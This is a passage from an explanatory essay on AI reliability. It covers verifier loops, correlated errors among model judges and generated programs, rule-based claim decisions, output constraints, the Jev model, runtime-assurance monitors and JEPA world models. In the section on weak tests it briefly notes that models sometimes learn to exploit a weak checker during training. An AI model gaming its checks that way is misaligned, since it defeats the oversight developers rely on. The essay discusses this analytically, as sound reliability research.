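The answer about undue burdens would pass every automatic check. *Reynolds* exists, no court has overruled it, and it describes *Casey*. To find the mistake, a reader has to notice that the cited passage depends on *Casey*, which is no longer law. A second language model or a hurried reviewer might also miss this. Checking citations also doesn't reveal an important case that the answer leaves out. If the search never found *Dobbs*, the answer could be wrong even if every citation in it were accurate.

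Retrieval gives a language model court decisions issued after its training ended, and a new core would need retrieval for the same reason. But retrieval does not make the model understand what it reads, so in law the argument for a different core depends on whether that core could read opinions more accurately than a language model.

For now, lawyers have to read the cited sources themselves, and Magesh and colleagues warn that checking every proposition by hand could use up the time the tools save. The student trial gives some reason to doubt this, because students with Vincent AI worked faster on most assignments and handed in no more hallucinations than students without AI. But the students were not answerable to a court, and they may have checked less than a lawyer should.

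## Checking outputs, from formal proof to model judges

Searching a database for a cited case is a simple way to check an answer before anyone relies on it. Many systems put such a check inside a loop that engineers call generate-and-check. The language model writes a draft, and a verifier accepts or rejects it. If the verifier rejects the draft, the model tries again, up to a set limit. The system returns the first draft that passes, or abstains if none does. This works best when a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognise, such as a certificate that shows a number is prime.

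How well the loop works depends mostly on the verifier's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts. A sound verifier has a rate of zero because it never accepts an output that violates the specification, which states precisely what a correct output must satisfy. It may still reject some correct outputs, but that only means more tries.

### Four kinds of verifier

Proof checkers are the strongest way to check an output. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and observe that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). In a formal language such as Lean, every step of that proof must follow from a stated definition or rule, and a program confirms that it does. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how convincing it looks. The guarantee assumes that the checker has no bugs, so its designers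 keep the code that accepts or rejects proofs small.

Tests are weaker than formal proofs because they compare a program's results with the expected ones only on chosen inputs, so a program can pass and still fail on other inputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give the example of a program that should return only the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

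If the database is right, a lookup can settle a narrow question, such as whether a case exists or a drug label lists a certain dose. But an answer can pass such a check and still be wrong about the law, as the *Reynolds* citation showed.

A model judge is a language model that reads an output and gives a verdict. It needs no formal specification, so it can assess a legal memo or a treatment plan as a whole, which the other verifiers can't do. But measuring its false acceptance rate requires people to grade a sample of the outputs it judged.

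Sound verifiers are rare outside mathematics. Stroebl and colleagues list 20 papers that use verifiers with language models. Eight of them used a sound verifier, always a proof checker for mathematics.

### A model that proposes and critics that decide

The classic argument for generate-and-check is *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. The paper argues that language models cannot reliably make or check plans, but are a rich source of ideas. In its design, the model proposes plans, and separate programs called critics decide whether to accept them.

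One test case is Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacked blocks. The language model receives the starting position and the goal and guesses a list of moves. It then converts the list into a format that VAL, a plan-checking program, can read. VAL checks that each move is legal at that point (for example, that nothing is on top of the block to be lifted) and that the last move reaches the goal. If the plan fails, a controller adds a bare rejection, a list of all the errors or a suggested repair to the next prompt.

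Other tasks may need several critics. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether a trip stays within budget, while soft critics assess style. A language model can serve as a soft critic. A plan reaches the user only if it passes every hard critic. People help write the rules beforehand but don't intervene during planning, partly because someone who keeps prompting a model can steer it towards the right answer without noticing.

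The hard critics therefore make the system sound, but it depends on the language model to find a solution. GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of 600 Blocks World problems, and with feedback from VAL it solved 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the puzzle by renaming its actions and objects, success was only about 10% even with VAL, because the model rarely guessed a workable plan. Every plan the system returned was still correct under VAL's rules.

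In graph colouring, neighbouring points in a network must have different colours. GPT-4 did worse on this task when it criticised its own answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

These models are several generations old, so their scores don't show how well current models can plan. The argument for sound critics does not depend on the scores, because even a much better planner would make some mistakes that a sound critic could catch. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional planning program can be orders of magnitude cheaper on problems it can solve. They recommend the loop for problems too varied for such a program, where separate critics can each check one aspect.

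### How many errors get through

Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are wrong, and a checker passes 5% of the wrong drafts and 98% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 5 of the 100 wrong ones pass, along with 882 of the 900 right ones. The share of accepted drafts that are wrong is 5 ÷ 887, or about 0.6%. In general it is

wf ÷ (wf + (1 − w)r)

where w is the share of drafts that are wrong, f is the false acceptance rate and r is the share of right drafts that pass.

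If the checker instead has the same blind spots as the model and passes 50% of the wrong drafts, the share of accepted drafts that are wrong becomes 50 ÷ 932, or about 5.4%. More than nine times as many errors get through as before. A developer could easily expect the lower figure and get the higher one, for example by measuring f on mistakes planted by researchers instead of on the model's own. With a sound checker f is zero, so no accepted draft violates the specification, however bad the model is.

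### Why retries add risk

Each retry gives a wrong draft another chance to pass. The system returns a wrong answer on a particular try only if it gets that far, the draft is wrong and the checker accepts it. The probability of all three is at most f. Because the system stops at the first acceptance, it can return a wrong answer on only one try, so the probabilities for the separate tries add up. With at most q tries,

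P(wrong answer) ≤ q × f

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove a version of this for robot planning. The tries need not be independent, but f must be a limit that holds for any wrong draft, whatever came before it. An average over many drafts is not enough, because a model may keep producing the kind of error the checker tends to miss.

Most retries also go to hard questions. Suppose the 10% of drafts that are wrong come from 100 questions the model always gets wrong, and it always gets the other 900 right. The table uses the first checker above and assumes its verdicts on successive tries are independent.

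| Tries allowed | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 882 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 900 | 14 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 900 | 40 | 4.3% |
| No limit | 900 | 100 | 10% |

A second try recovers nearly all the right answers that the checker rejected at first. Further tries add almost nothing but errors, and with unlimited tries the checker provides no benefit.

On other questions a model may need many tries to succeed. If 10% of its drafts are right and the checker passes 98% of those, the chance that no right draft passes is about 36% in ten tries and about 0.6% in fifty. But to guarantee a false acceptance probability of at most 1% over fifty tries, f must be no more than 0.02% under the formula. A sound checker avoids this conflict because its f is zero, so q × f is zero for any number of tries.

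A wholly correct draft of a long plan can be extremely rare. Soh and Lim prove that the number of tries plain resampling needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. A feedback loop can avoid this if the feedback multiplies the chance of a valid draft with each try. This is a reason to prefer critics that identify the faulty step, as Kambhampati and colleagues propose, over critics that only accept or reject.

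### The limits of weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of retries on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker, then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of hidden tests to find the wrong ones. For HumanEval, each model wrote at least 200 programs per task.

Weaker models wrote more wrong programs, and a larger share of their programs that passed were wrong. This limits how much resampling can help. If a strong model is right on its first try more often than a weak model's accepted programs are right, the weak model can't catch up, however many tries it gets. Several of the weaker models could not match a single try by GPT-4o.

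The researchers then gave each right program one point and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, a program is worth returning only if its chance of being right is above 80%. At that penalty, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models, and with a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. Programs for the easy tasks passed within a few tries, and the harder tasks that remained produced more wrong programs that passed.

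The best number of tries varied a lot between model families. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones write far better programs, so the measured rates are out of date. The ceiling still applies to any checker that accepts some wrong outputs. Developers also use such checkers to reward models during training, and models sometimes learn to exploit a weak checker instead of solving the task.

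### Programs that fail together

Using more than one checker seems an easy way to reduce false acceptances. If two checkers each passed 5% of wrong drafts and their errors were independent, only 0.25% of wrong drafts would pass both. Software engineers once hoped for the same benefit from N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and a majority vote decides each output.

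The best-known test of this idea is the 1986 experiment, mentioned earlier, in which 27 versions of a program failed together more often than independence would predict. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write the programs, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together.

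Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and its researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could show that the versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the arguments for assuming they do are too weak.

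In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different companies' agents had written them in different languages.

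Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake in geometry. The task requires deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, but that is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while a circle of radius 5 contains them. A program with this mistake would wrongly return "no" when checking whether the points fit in a circle of radius 6. If two programs in a group of three have the mistake, they outvote the correct one.

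Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and the other two programs in a group usually outvoted it. Voting therefore worked much better against errors peculiar to one program than against shared ones. Ron and colleagues used only one task, and its specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it in training.

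Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They collected programs from 12 models for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt.

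### Judges with the same blind spots

Language models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would then agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong.

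Such agreement raises a judge's false acceptance rate. Suppose a judge answers each question itself and approves any answer that matches its own. If it is wrong on half the questions that the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it approves 30% of the first model's wrong answers. If it chose among the wrong answers at random, it would approve about 17%. Kim and colleagues tested judges of this kind and found that they overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

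Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on about one item in eleven.

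The sample deliberately included sentences that people disagree on, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found a similar estimate, about two effective judges, on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one.

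A model judge that is built differently from a language model may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models and found that both tended to err on the same items. It covered only two specialised models, and disagreement among the human graders may explain part of the overlap. Still, developers who propose a new core system as a check on language models would need to measure whether its errors are independent of theirs.

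Researchers disagree about whether better voting methods can help much. Kohli found that established methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the right answers. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that giving less weight to judges that depend on one another works better than a majority vote. It also reports that, across 18 models, stronger dependence was associated with a greater tendency to approve wrong answers. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead takes approvals that look risky and checks them against sources. This is more promising than another vote because a source can contain information that none of the judges has.

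These results largely support Dan Klein's complaint that models checking other models produce correlated errors. Such checks are still worth using, since catching even half the errors helps. But developers have to test a judge on the errors of the particular model it will check, and they should not treat agreement among several judges as proof that an output is correct.

### Why mathematics and software suit this approach

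In mathematics, a researcher can state a problem in a formal language, and a proof checker can test whether a proposed proof is valid. A failed attempt harms nobody, so a language model can make thousands. Kambhampati and colleagues point to two systems that work this way, FunSearch and AlphaGeometry. Both pair a language model that suggests ideas with a program that rejects the bad ones. In FunSearch, that program evaluates the solutions the model guesses, and in AlphaGeometry, it is a symbolic program for geometry.

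The guarantee covers only the formal text that the checker has verified. A proof that a language model writes in ordinary mathematical prose may be correct, but experts still have to check it. To get the guarantee, someone has to translate the proof into the formal language and spell out steps that a human reader would accept without comment. A language model can attempt the translation too, because the checker will reject any step that does not follow.

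Proof can also cover software. For example, a proof can show that a sorting program works on every possible list, not just the 1,000 lists used to test it. The programmer first has to define "works" formally, but most programs have no such definition, so programmers usually rely on tests. Stroebl and colleagues note that real projects rarely have suitable tests written by people in advance. If a language model writes both the program and its tests, both may contain the same mistake about what the program should do.

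### Proving the wrong thing

A program can satisfy its specification and still cause harm if the specification is wrong. The Cockcroft-Gault equation that ChatGPT wrote out for the vancomycin patient is the version for men. For women, the standard version multiplies the result by 0.85. If a programmer forgot this and specified the men's equation for everyone, a proof checker could still confirm that the program computes that equation correctly for every age, weight and creatinine value. The program would overestimate every woman's clearance by about 18%, and a dose based on it would be too high by the same percentage.

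The proof in this example is valid, but the requirement is wrong. Engineers use the term "specification gap" for the difference between what a specification states and what people need. More tests would not reveal the mistake if the programmer worked out the expected answers from the same equation, and neither would a vote among programs that all followed that equation. Translating a company's business rules into logic carries the same risk.

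Specifications can also be ambiguous. Knight and Leveson revised theirs before their experiment because an earlier study had exposed ambiguities. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues found another ambiguity in the same document. The specification allows two ways of measuring an angle, which agree in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when the program compares numbers with the limited precision the specification requires. Some programs failed because they used one way and the reference program used the other.

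A set of tests is also a kind of specification, written as examples, and it can reject acceptable programs or accept wrong ones. One HumanEval task does not make clear what a program should do with an empty list. The larger set of tests rejects programs that report an error instead of returning an empty list, although either choice is reasonable. The original tests accepted programs that were plainly wrong.

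Faulty tests also distort benchmarks. If Stroebl and colleagues had used the original tests both to select programs and to score them, every selected program would have counted as correct. Weaker models would then have seemed to catch up with stronger ones by making more attempts.

Someone still has to decide whether the specification is right. Kambhampati and colleagues let a language model draft the rules that the critics enforce, but ask human experts to correct and approve them. A specification can be much easier to review than the program that satisfies it. A pharmacist could spot the missing 0.85 in a one-line equation without reading the code or the proof.

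## Letting rules decide and limiting what the model may output

Explicit rules can determine an answer as well as check one. In some neurosymbolic systems, the language model only reads the request and fills in the facts, and a program applies the rules. Insurance and benefits suit this design because insurers and governments have already written down most of their rules. Companies also have a financial reason to want this design. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented.

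### A claim for water damage

Suppose a home insurance policy covers water damage from a sudden leak if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of discovering it. The customer pays the first $500. On 14 March 2026, a customer writes that she came home on 3 March from a long trip and found that her kitchen ceiling had collapsed. Her plumber thinks the pipe burst around 20 January, and repairs will cost $4,200.

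The language model extracts four facts from the letter: the leak was sudden, she discovered it on 3 March, she reported it on 14 March, and the cost is $4,200. The insurer has already translated its policy into rules:

covered = sudden leak AND (date reported − date discovered ≤ 30 days)

payment = repair cost − $500, if covered

A program applies the rules. The customer reported the damage after 11 days, so the policy covers it and the insurer pays $3,700. The program also returns the derivation, which lists the facts, the rules and the arithmetic, so the customer or an auditor can check each step.

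Ordinary code can handle two rules. For hundreds that interact, engineers often use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. To prove that the policy covers this claim, the solver assumes the opposite and finds that this contradicts the rules and facts. If the letter left out the date she discovered the damage, the solver would find that the policy covers the claim for some dates but not others. The system could then ask her for the date instead of guessing.

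Suppose the model misreads the letter and enters 20 January as the date of discovery. The gap becomes 53 days, and the program rejects the claim. The decision is wrong even though the derivation is valid, so a reviewer can find the error only by comparing the derivation with the letter.

If a claim depends on six facts and the model has an independent 99% chance of reading each one correctly, it would misread at least one fact in about 59 of every 1,000 claims, though some of those errors would not change the decision.

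Some of the facts a rule needs are judgments. If the pipe had dripped for three weeks before it burst, people could disagree about whether the leak was sudden. The rule needs a yes or no, and whoever supplies it effectively decides the claim. If the language model supplies it, the rules add little protection. *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), an AWS article republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, concedes that automated reasoning needs precise rules and does not suit subjective decisions.

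### Checking the translation

A model can also mistranslate the policy itself. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) addresses this problem for medical-device software with a system called VERIMED. A language model translates the requirements into logic several times, and a solver tests whether the versions agree. For the insurance policy, one version might use "≤ 30 days" and another "< 30 days". The solver would then produce a counterexample, such as a customer who reports the damage exactly 30 days after finding it, and the insurer would have to decide what the policy means. But all the versions may contain the same mistake, which this comparison would not detect.

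*FOL-Proof* (2026) instead compares a translation with the meanings that the original sentence allows. For example, "All repairs are not covered" could mean that the insurer covers none of them or only some. The paper also describes VeriTrans, a system that translates the logic back into ordinary language and accepts the translation if the result is similar enough to the original. These methods can find mistakes in translation, but they can't show whether the customer's letter is true.

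### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks chatbot answers against a company's rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the company uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters, and language models extract variables and logical rules from it. The service scores how faithfully the rules represent the document and links each one to the statements it came from. After testing and correcting the rules, the company attaches an unchangeable version of them to its chatbot.

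When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into the policy's variables, and a logic program compares the translation with the rules. The program may find that the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on an unstated assumption. It can also report that the wording is ambiguous or the rules are too complex.

The chatbot still writes the answer. The service returns its finding but does not block the answer, so the company's own software has to decide whether to show it, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. A positive result covers only the facts its variables record. In AWS's example, a student says he can hand in his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The service might accept his claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

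AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's own best-case figure. It concerns only correct answers, so an insurer would also need to know how often the service accepts wrong ones. AWS also promises "provable assurance", but the proof covers only the logical step, and AWS acknowledges in the service's documentation that accuracy depends on the translation into logic.

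The customer results in AWS News' *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026) are mostly about time saved. Amazon Logistics, for example, cut an engineering review from eight hours to minutes. Independent tests of the service's error rate are hard to find.

*VERAFI* (2025) describes a system for financial decisions that puts similar rules in the model's prompt as guidance instead of checking the finished answer against them. This may reduce the model's mistakes, but rules in a prompt can't stop the model from breaking them.

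### The return of expert systems

In TechRadar's *AI conversations at Davos have sprinted ahead* (2026), the vice-president of engineering at UnlikelyAI, a company that promotes neurosymbolic systems, argues that these systems already provide reliable AI. The article compares their rules to a spreadsheet, which always gives the same result for the same input and never invents a total that merely sounds right. This is true of the calculation, but if a language model enters the numbers from a letter and reads that letter differently the second time, the total will differ too.

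Programs that make decisions by following rules are much older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, developers built expert systems by writing specialists' knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. MYCIN, at Stanford, recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections, and XCON worked out which components each order for a Digital Equipment Corporation computer needed.

These systems were hard to build because specialists often could not explain how they made their own decisions. They were also hard to maintain because a new rule could interact with old ones in unexpected ways. XCON needed constant revision as the company's products changed. The systems handled unforeseen cases badly, and they couldn't read text such as a letter, so someone had to enter the facts.

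Language models make some of this work easier because they can read the letter and draft rules from a policy document. One Amazon customer, FETG, cut the effort of setting up rules by 80%, according to AWS News. Someone still has to approve the rules and revise them when the policy changes. If an experienced claims handler follows a rule that nobody has written down, the model has no document to draft it from.

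### Limiting what the model can output

Developers can also restrict an ordinary language model's output through constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others before sampling each token. The company .txt gives the example of a rule that limits refunds to $500. If the decoder enforces this rule, the model cannot approve a $501 refund, but it can still approve $480 for a customer who is owed nothing.

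These restrictions can also hide doubt. Suppose a model gives "I can't tell" a probability of 90%, "covered" 6% and "not covered" 4%. If the developer allows only the last two answers, rescaling gives them 60% and 40%, and the model's most likely answer is lost. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) also notes that allowing only a final answer can reduce accuracy on tasks where the model benefits from working through intermediate steps.

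Another approach is to let ordinary code write most of the output. Microsoft (2026) describes a system that turns log entries into a structured document. Code copies fields such as severity from each entry. The language model chooses only the entry's section and classification. Code then uses the entry's ID to merge those choices into the document. The model therefore cannot change an entry's severity, though it can still put the entry in the wrong section.

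Scaled Cognition builds the restriction into its model, APT, which predicts actions and structured objects instead of free text. According to Baseten's *APT-1 (Agentic Pretrained Transformer)*, the model's training data is synthetic and pairs conversations with the actions that should follow. For an insurer, such an action might be opening a claim. Predicting actions is closer to what the customer needs than predicting the next word, but the model can learn the right action only if the synthetic data contains it.

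Baseten, which hosts APT, repeats the claim that the model is "hallucination-free". The Next Web reports that companies using Scaled Cognition's models are on track to automate more than a billion customer support interactions in twelve months. If one in 1,000 of those interactions contained an error, more than a million would be affected.

### Whether Jev can hallucinate

TypeSafe AI, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI engineer Diogo Almeida, released a more restricted model, Jev, in September 2026. A developer sends Jev some text and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. Jev can choose among up to 255 options, place the text on a scale or give the probability that a statement is true. It returns a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. For the water damage claim, a developer could ask whether the leak was sudden. Jev cannot compare dates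 or do arithmetic, according to TypeSafe's documentation as reported in Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), so ordinary code would have to check the 30-day limit.

Almeida claims that Jev "can't hallucinate". Protos' *Meet Jev, the AI that claims it can't hallucinate* objects that this simply follows from Jev choosing among fixed options. Jev can't invent a court case or a policy clause, which is an advantage. But it can still hallucinate in the sense of being confidently wrong, for example if it gives "covered" a probability of 97% when the policy excludes the claim.

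Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, measured how often Jev chooses correctly on 37 public datasets, without training it on examples from them. Some of the results were:

| Task | Number of options | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive or negative? (IMDB) | 2 | 96.5% |
| What does this user want? (CLINC150) | 151 | 89.5% |
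| What does this bank customer want? (Banking77) | 77 | 79.7% |
| Does the source support this claim? (LLM-AggreFact) | 2 | 78.6% |
| Which emotion does this text express? (Emotion) | 6 | 58.5% |

The figure for LLM-AggreFact is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims, so random guessing would score 50%. Some errors may come from flaws in the datasets, since Banking77's categories overlap and Emotion's labels come from unreliable hashtags.

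Jev did much worse when asked whether clauses in consumer contracts were void under German law. It scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 means finding every void clause with no false alarms. Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model given the same requests, did not identify any void clauses.

A fixed list also causes errors when it lacks the right answer, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 and some option always comes first. CLINC150 includes an option for requests that fit none of the other categories. Jev chose it for 77.6% of such requests and put the rest into a wrong category. In *TypedBench* (2026), rewording the question changed Jev's answer about 21% of the time when Jev rated the priority of a support ticket, but only 0.2% of the time when Jev judged whether a message was phishing.

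A developer can use Jev's probabilities to decide which cases a person should check. PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?* reports that TypeSafe suggests starting by acting automatically on answers above 0.9 and sending those below 0.5 to a person. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities for choices were well calibrated overall. But *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports that answers given a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 only 44% of the time. A single correction, fitted on 50 labelled messages, reduced the calibration error by a third.

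*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) explains why no model can be calibrated for every user. Suppose a model assigns a claim an 80% chance of being fraudulent, and this is accurate for an insurer where half the claims are fraudulent. At an insurer where only 5% are fraudulent, the same evidence implies a chance of about 17%. Jev would give both insurers the same answer to the same request, so each has to test the probabilities on its own claims.

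Jev also gives no reasons. In *TypeSafe AI Jev*, Neely (2026) warns that this may rule it out where the law requires an explanation. If Jev only supplied facts to a rule-based program, the insurer could explain how the rules led to the decision, but not why Jev classified the leak as sudden.

### A verified fallback for machines

A system limited to permitted actions can still choose an unsafe one. Deußer and colleagues also had Jev play FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid with holes in the ice. Jev chose only from the moves the game allows, but it almost never moved away from the goal to avoid a hole. Whether a move is safe depends on the player's position, as it does for a vehicle or a robot arm.

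Engineers can deal with this through runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex, unverified controller, which could be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple monitor hands control to a verified fallback when the machine nears a state from which the fallback could no longer keep it safe. F-16 fighters have a similar system that takes over from the pilot to avoid crashing into the ground.

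For example, a driverless vehicle approaches a wall at 10 metres per second. The monitor checks it ten times a second, and the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor has to assume that the controller will accelerate as hard as it can until the next check. If the maximum acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle could travel another 1.0 metre and reach 10.2 metres per second. It would then need

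10.2² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 10.4 metres

to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback if the wall is less than about 11.4 metres away. The vehicle will stop in time even if the controller is trying to hit the wall.

This guarantee holds only if the engineers have a precise definition of an unsafe state, a reliable limit on how fast the machine can approach one, and a proof that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor might activate it. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle in the example by only 3 metres per second squared, it could hit the wall at more than 6 metres per second. It could also hit the wall if a sensor overestimated the distance or the monitor had a bug.

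Stopping is also not always safe. An aircraft has to keep flying, and cutting off a patient's drug can be as dangerous as giving too much. A claims system can pass a difficult case to a person, but its monitor would first have to detect that the case is difficult, and it has no measurement like distance to the wall to show that a letter has been misread.

### Scaffolding or a new foundation

Amazon's checks are scaffolding, since the chatbot still writes the answer. Constrained decoding is also scaffolding, because it leaves the model's training and structure unchanged. A claims system in which rules determine the payment is closer to a new foundation, although deciding by rules is an old approach and the system still needs a language model to read the letter.

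Jev is harder to classify because TypeSafe has not published its architecture or training data. The company describes it as "neither small nor an LLM". Its output format does not require a new foundation, since Deußer and colleagues obtained the same kind of output from Qwen by reading the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers. Jev scored higher on 27 of the 37 datasets, but outsiders cannot tell whether that comes from its architecture, its training or its size. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 early papers on Jev and similar models and found no evidence that the format itself improves accuracy. Jev is also not fully deterministic, as 4 of 510 labels changed in one of those papers when the researchers repeated the same requests.

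How much the result depends on the learned model matters more than the category. If the vehicle's controller gets worse, the ride may become jerky and the fallback may take over more often, but the vehicle will still stop before the wall as long as the engineers' assumptions hold. If the language model in the claims system gets worse, it will misread more letters, and the insurer will make more wrong decisions even though its rules are correct.

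## World models and energy-based models

A system with rules and monitors to block bad actions still needs a way to choose good ones. Yann LeCun believes a machine can choose good actions reliably only if it can predict their consequences. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him as saying that he does not understand how people can think of building agents without that ability.

A system that makes such predictions is a world model. The vancomycin software contains a small one, with equations that people wrote by hand. LeCun wants machines to learn much broader models from video and other sensor data.

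### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

LeCun told Gamble that he spent about ten years failing at this because his systems tried to predict every pixel of a video, and much of what a camera records is unpredictable. If someone balances a pen upright on his hand and lets go, the pen will fall, but nobody can predict which way.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has an encoder E, a network that turns an image into a long list of numbers called its encoding, and a predictor P. When the system learns about actions, training reduces the error

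|P(E(x), a) − E(y)|

where x is what the camera sees now, a is an action and y is what the camera sees afterwards. The bars mean the sum of the differences between the two lists, ignoring their signs. Because the system predicts the encoding of y rather than y itself, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the direction of the pen's fall.

An encoder could give every image the same encoding. The predictor would then always be right, but the encodings would be useless, a failure researchers call collapse. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) guards against it by taking the target encoding from a second copy of the encoder. That copy's parameters are a slowly moving average of the first one's, and the training error does not adjust them directly.

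V-JEPA 2 was trained in two stages. In the first, the model learned from more than a million hours of internet video to predict the encodings of hidden parts of each clip. The second stage froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, along with a record of how the arm moved. This order matters because video is plentiful, while recordings of robots are scarce.

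LeCun also argues that vision supplies more data than text. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and roughly two million nerve fibres from the eyes to the brain each carry about one byte a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison overstates how much information vision provides, because one moment looks much like the next. But video shows how objects fall, slide and break, which people seldom write down.

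### Planning a robot's next move

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system then looks for actions that minimise

energy = |predicted encoding after the actions − encoding of the goal photograph|

In one test, the program tried 800 random movements, kept those with the lowest energy and sampled new ones near them, for ten rounds in all. The arm then made the best movement found, the camera took a new picture, and the search began again. Choosing each movement took 16 seconds.

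Assran and colleagues tried the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded movements. Each system attempted each task ten times in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
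| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a system that had never seen either laboratory, but it had human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied extra photographs of the object in the gripper and near its destination, so the system did not have to plan the whole sequence. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The samples are also small, so even 20 successes in 20 attempts at reaching are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

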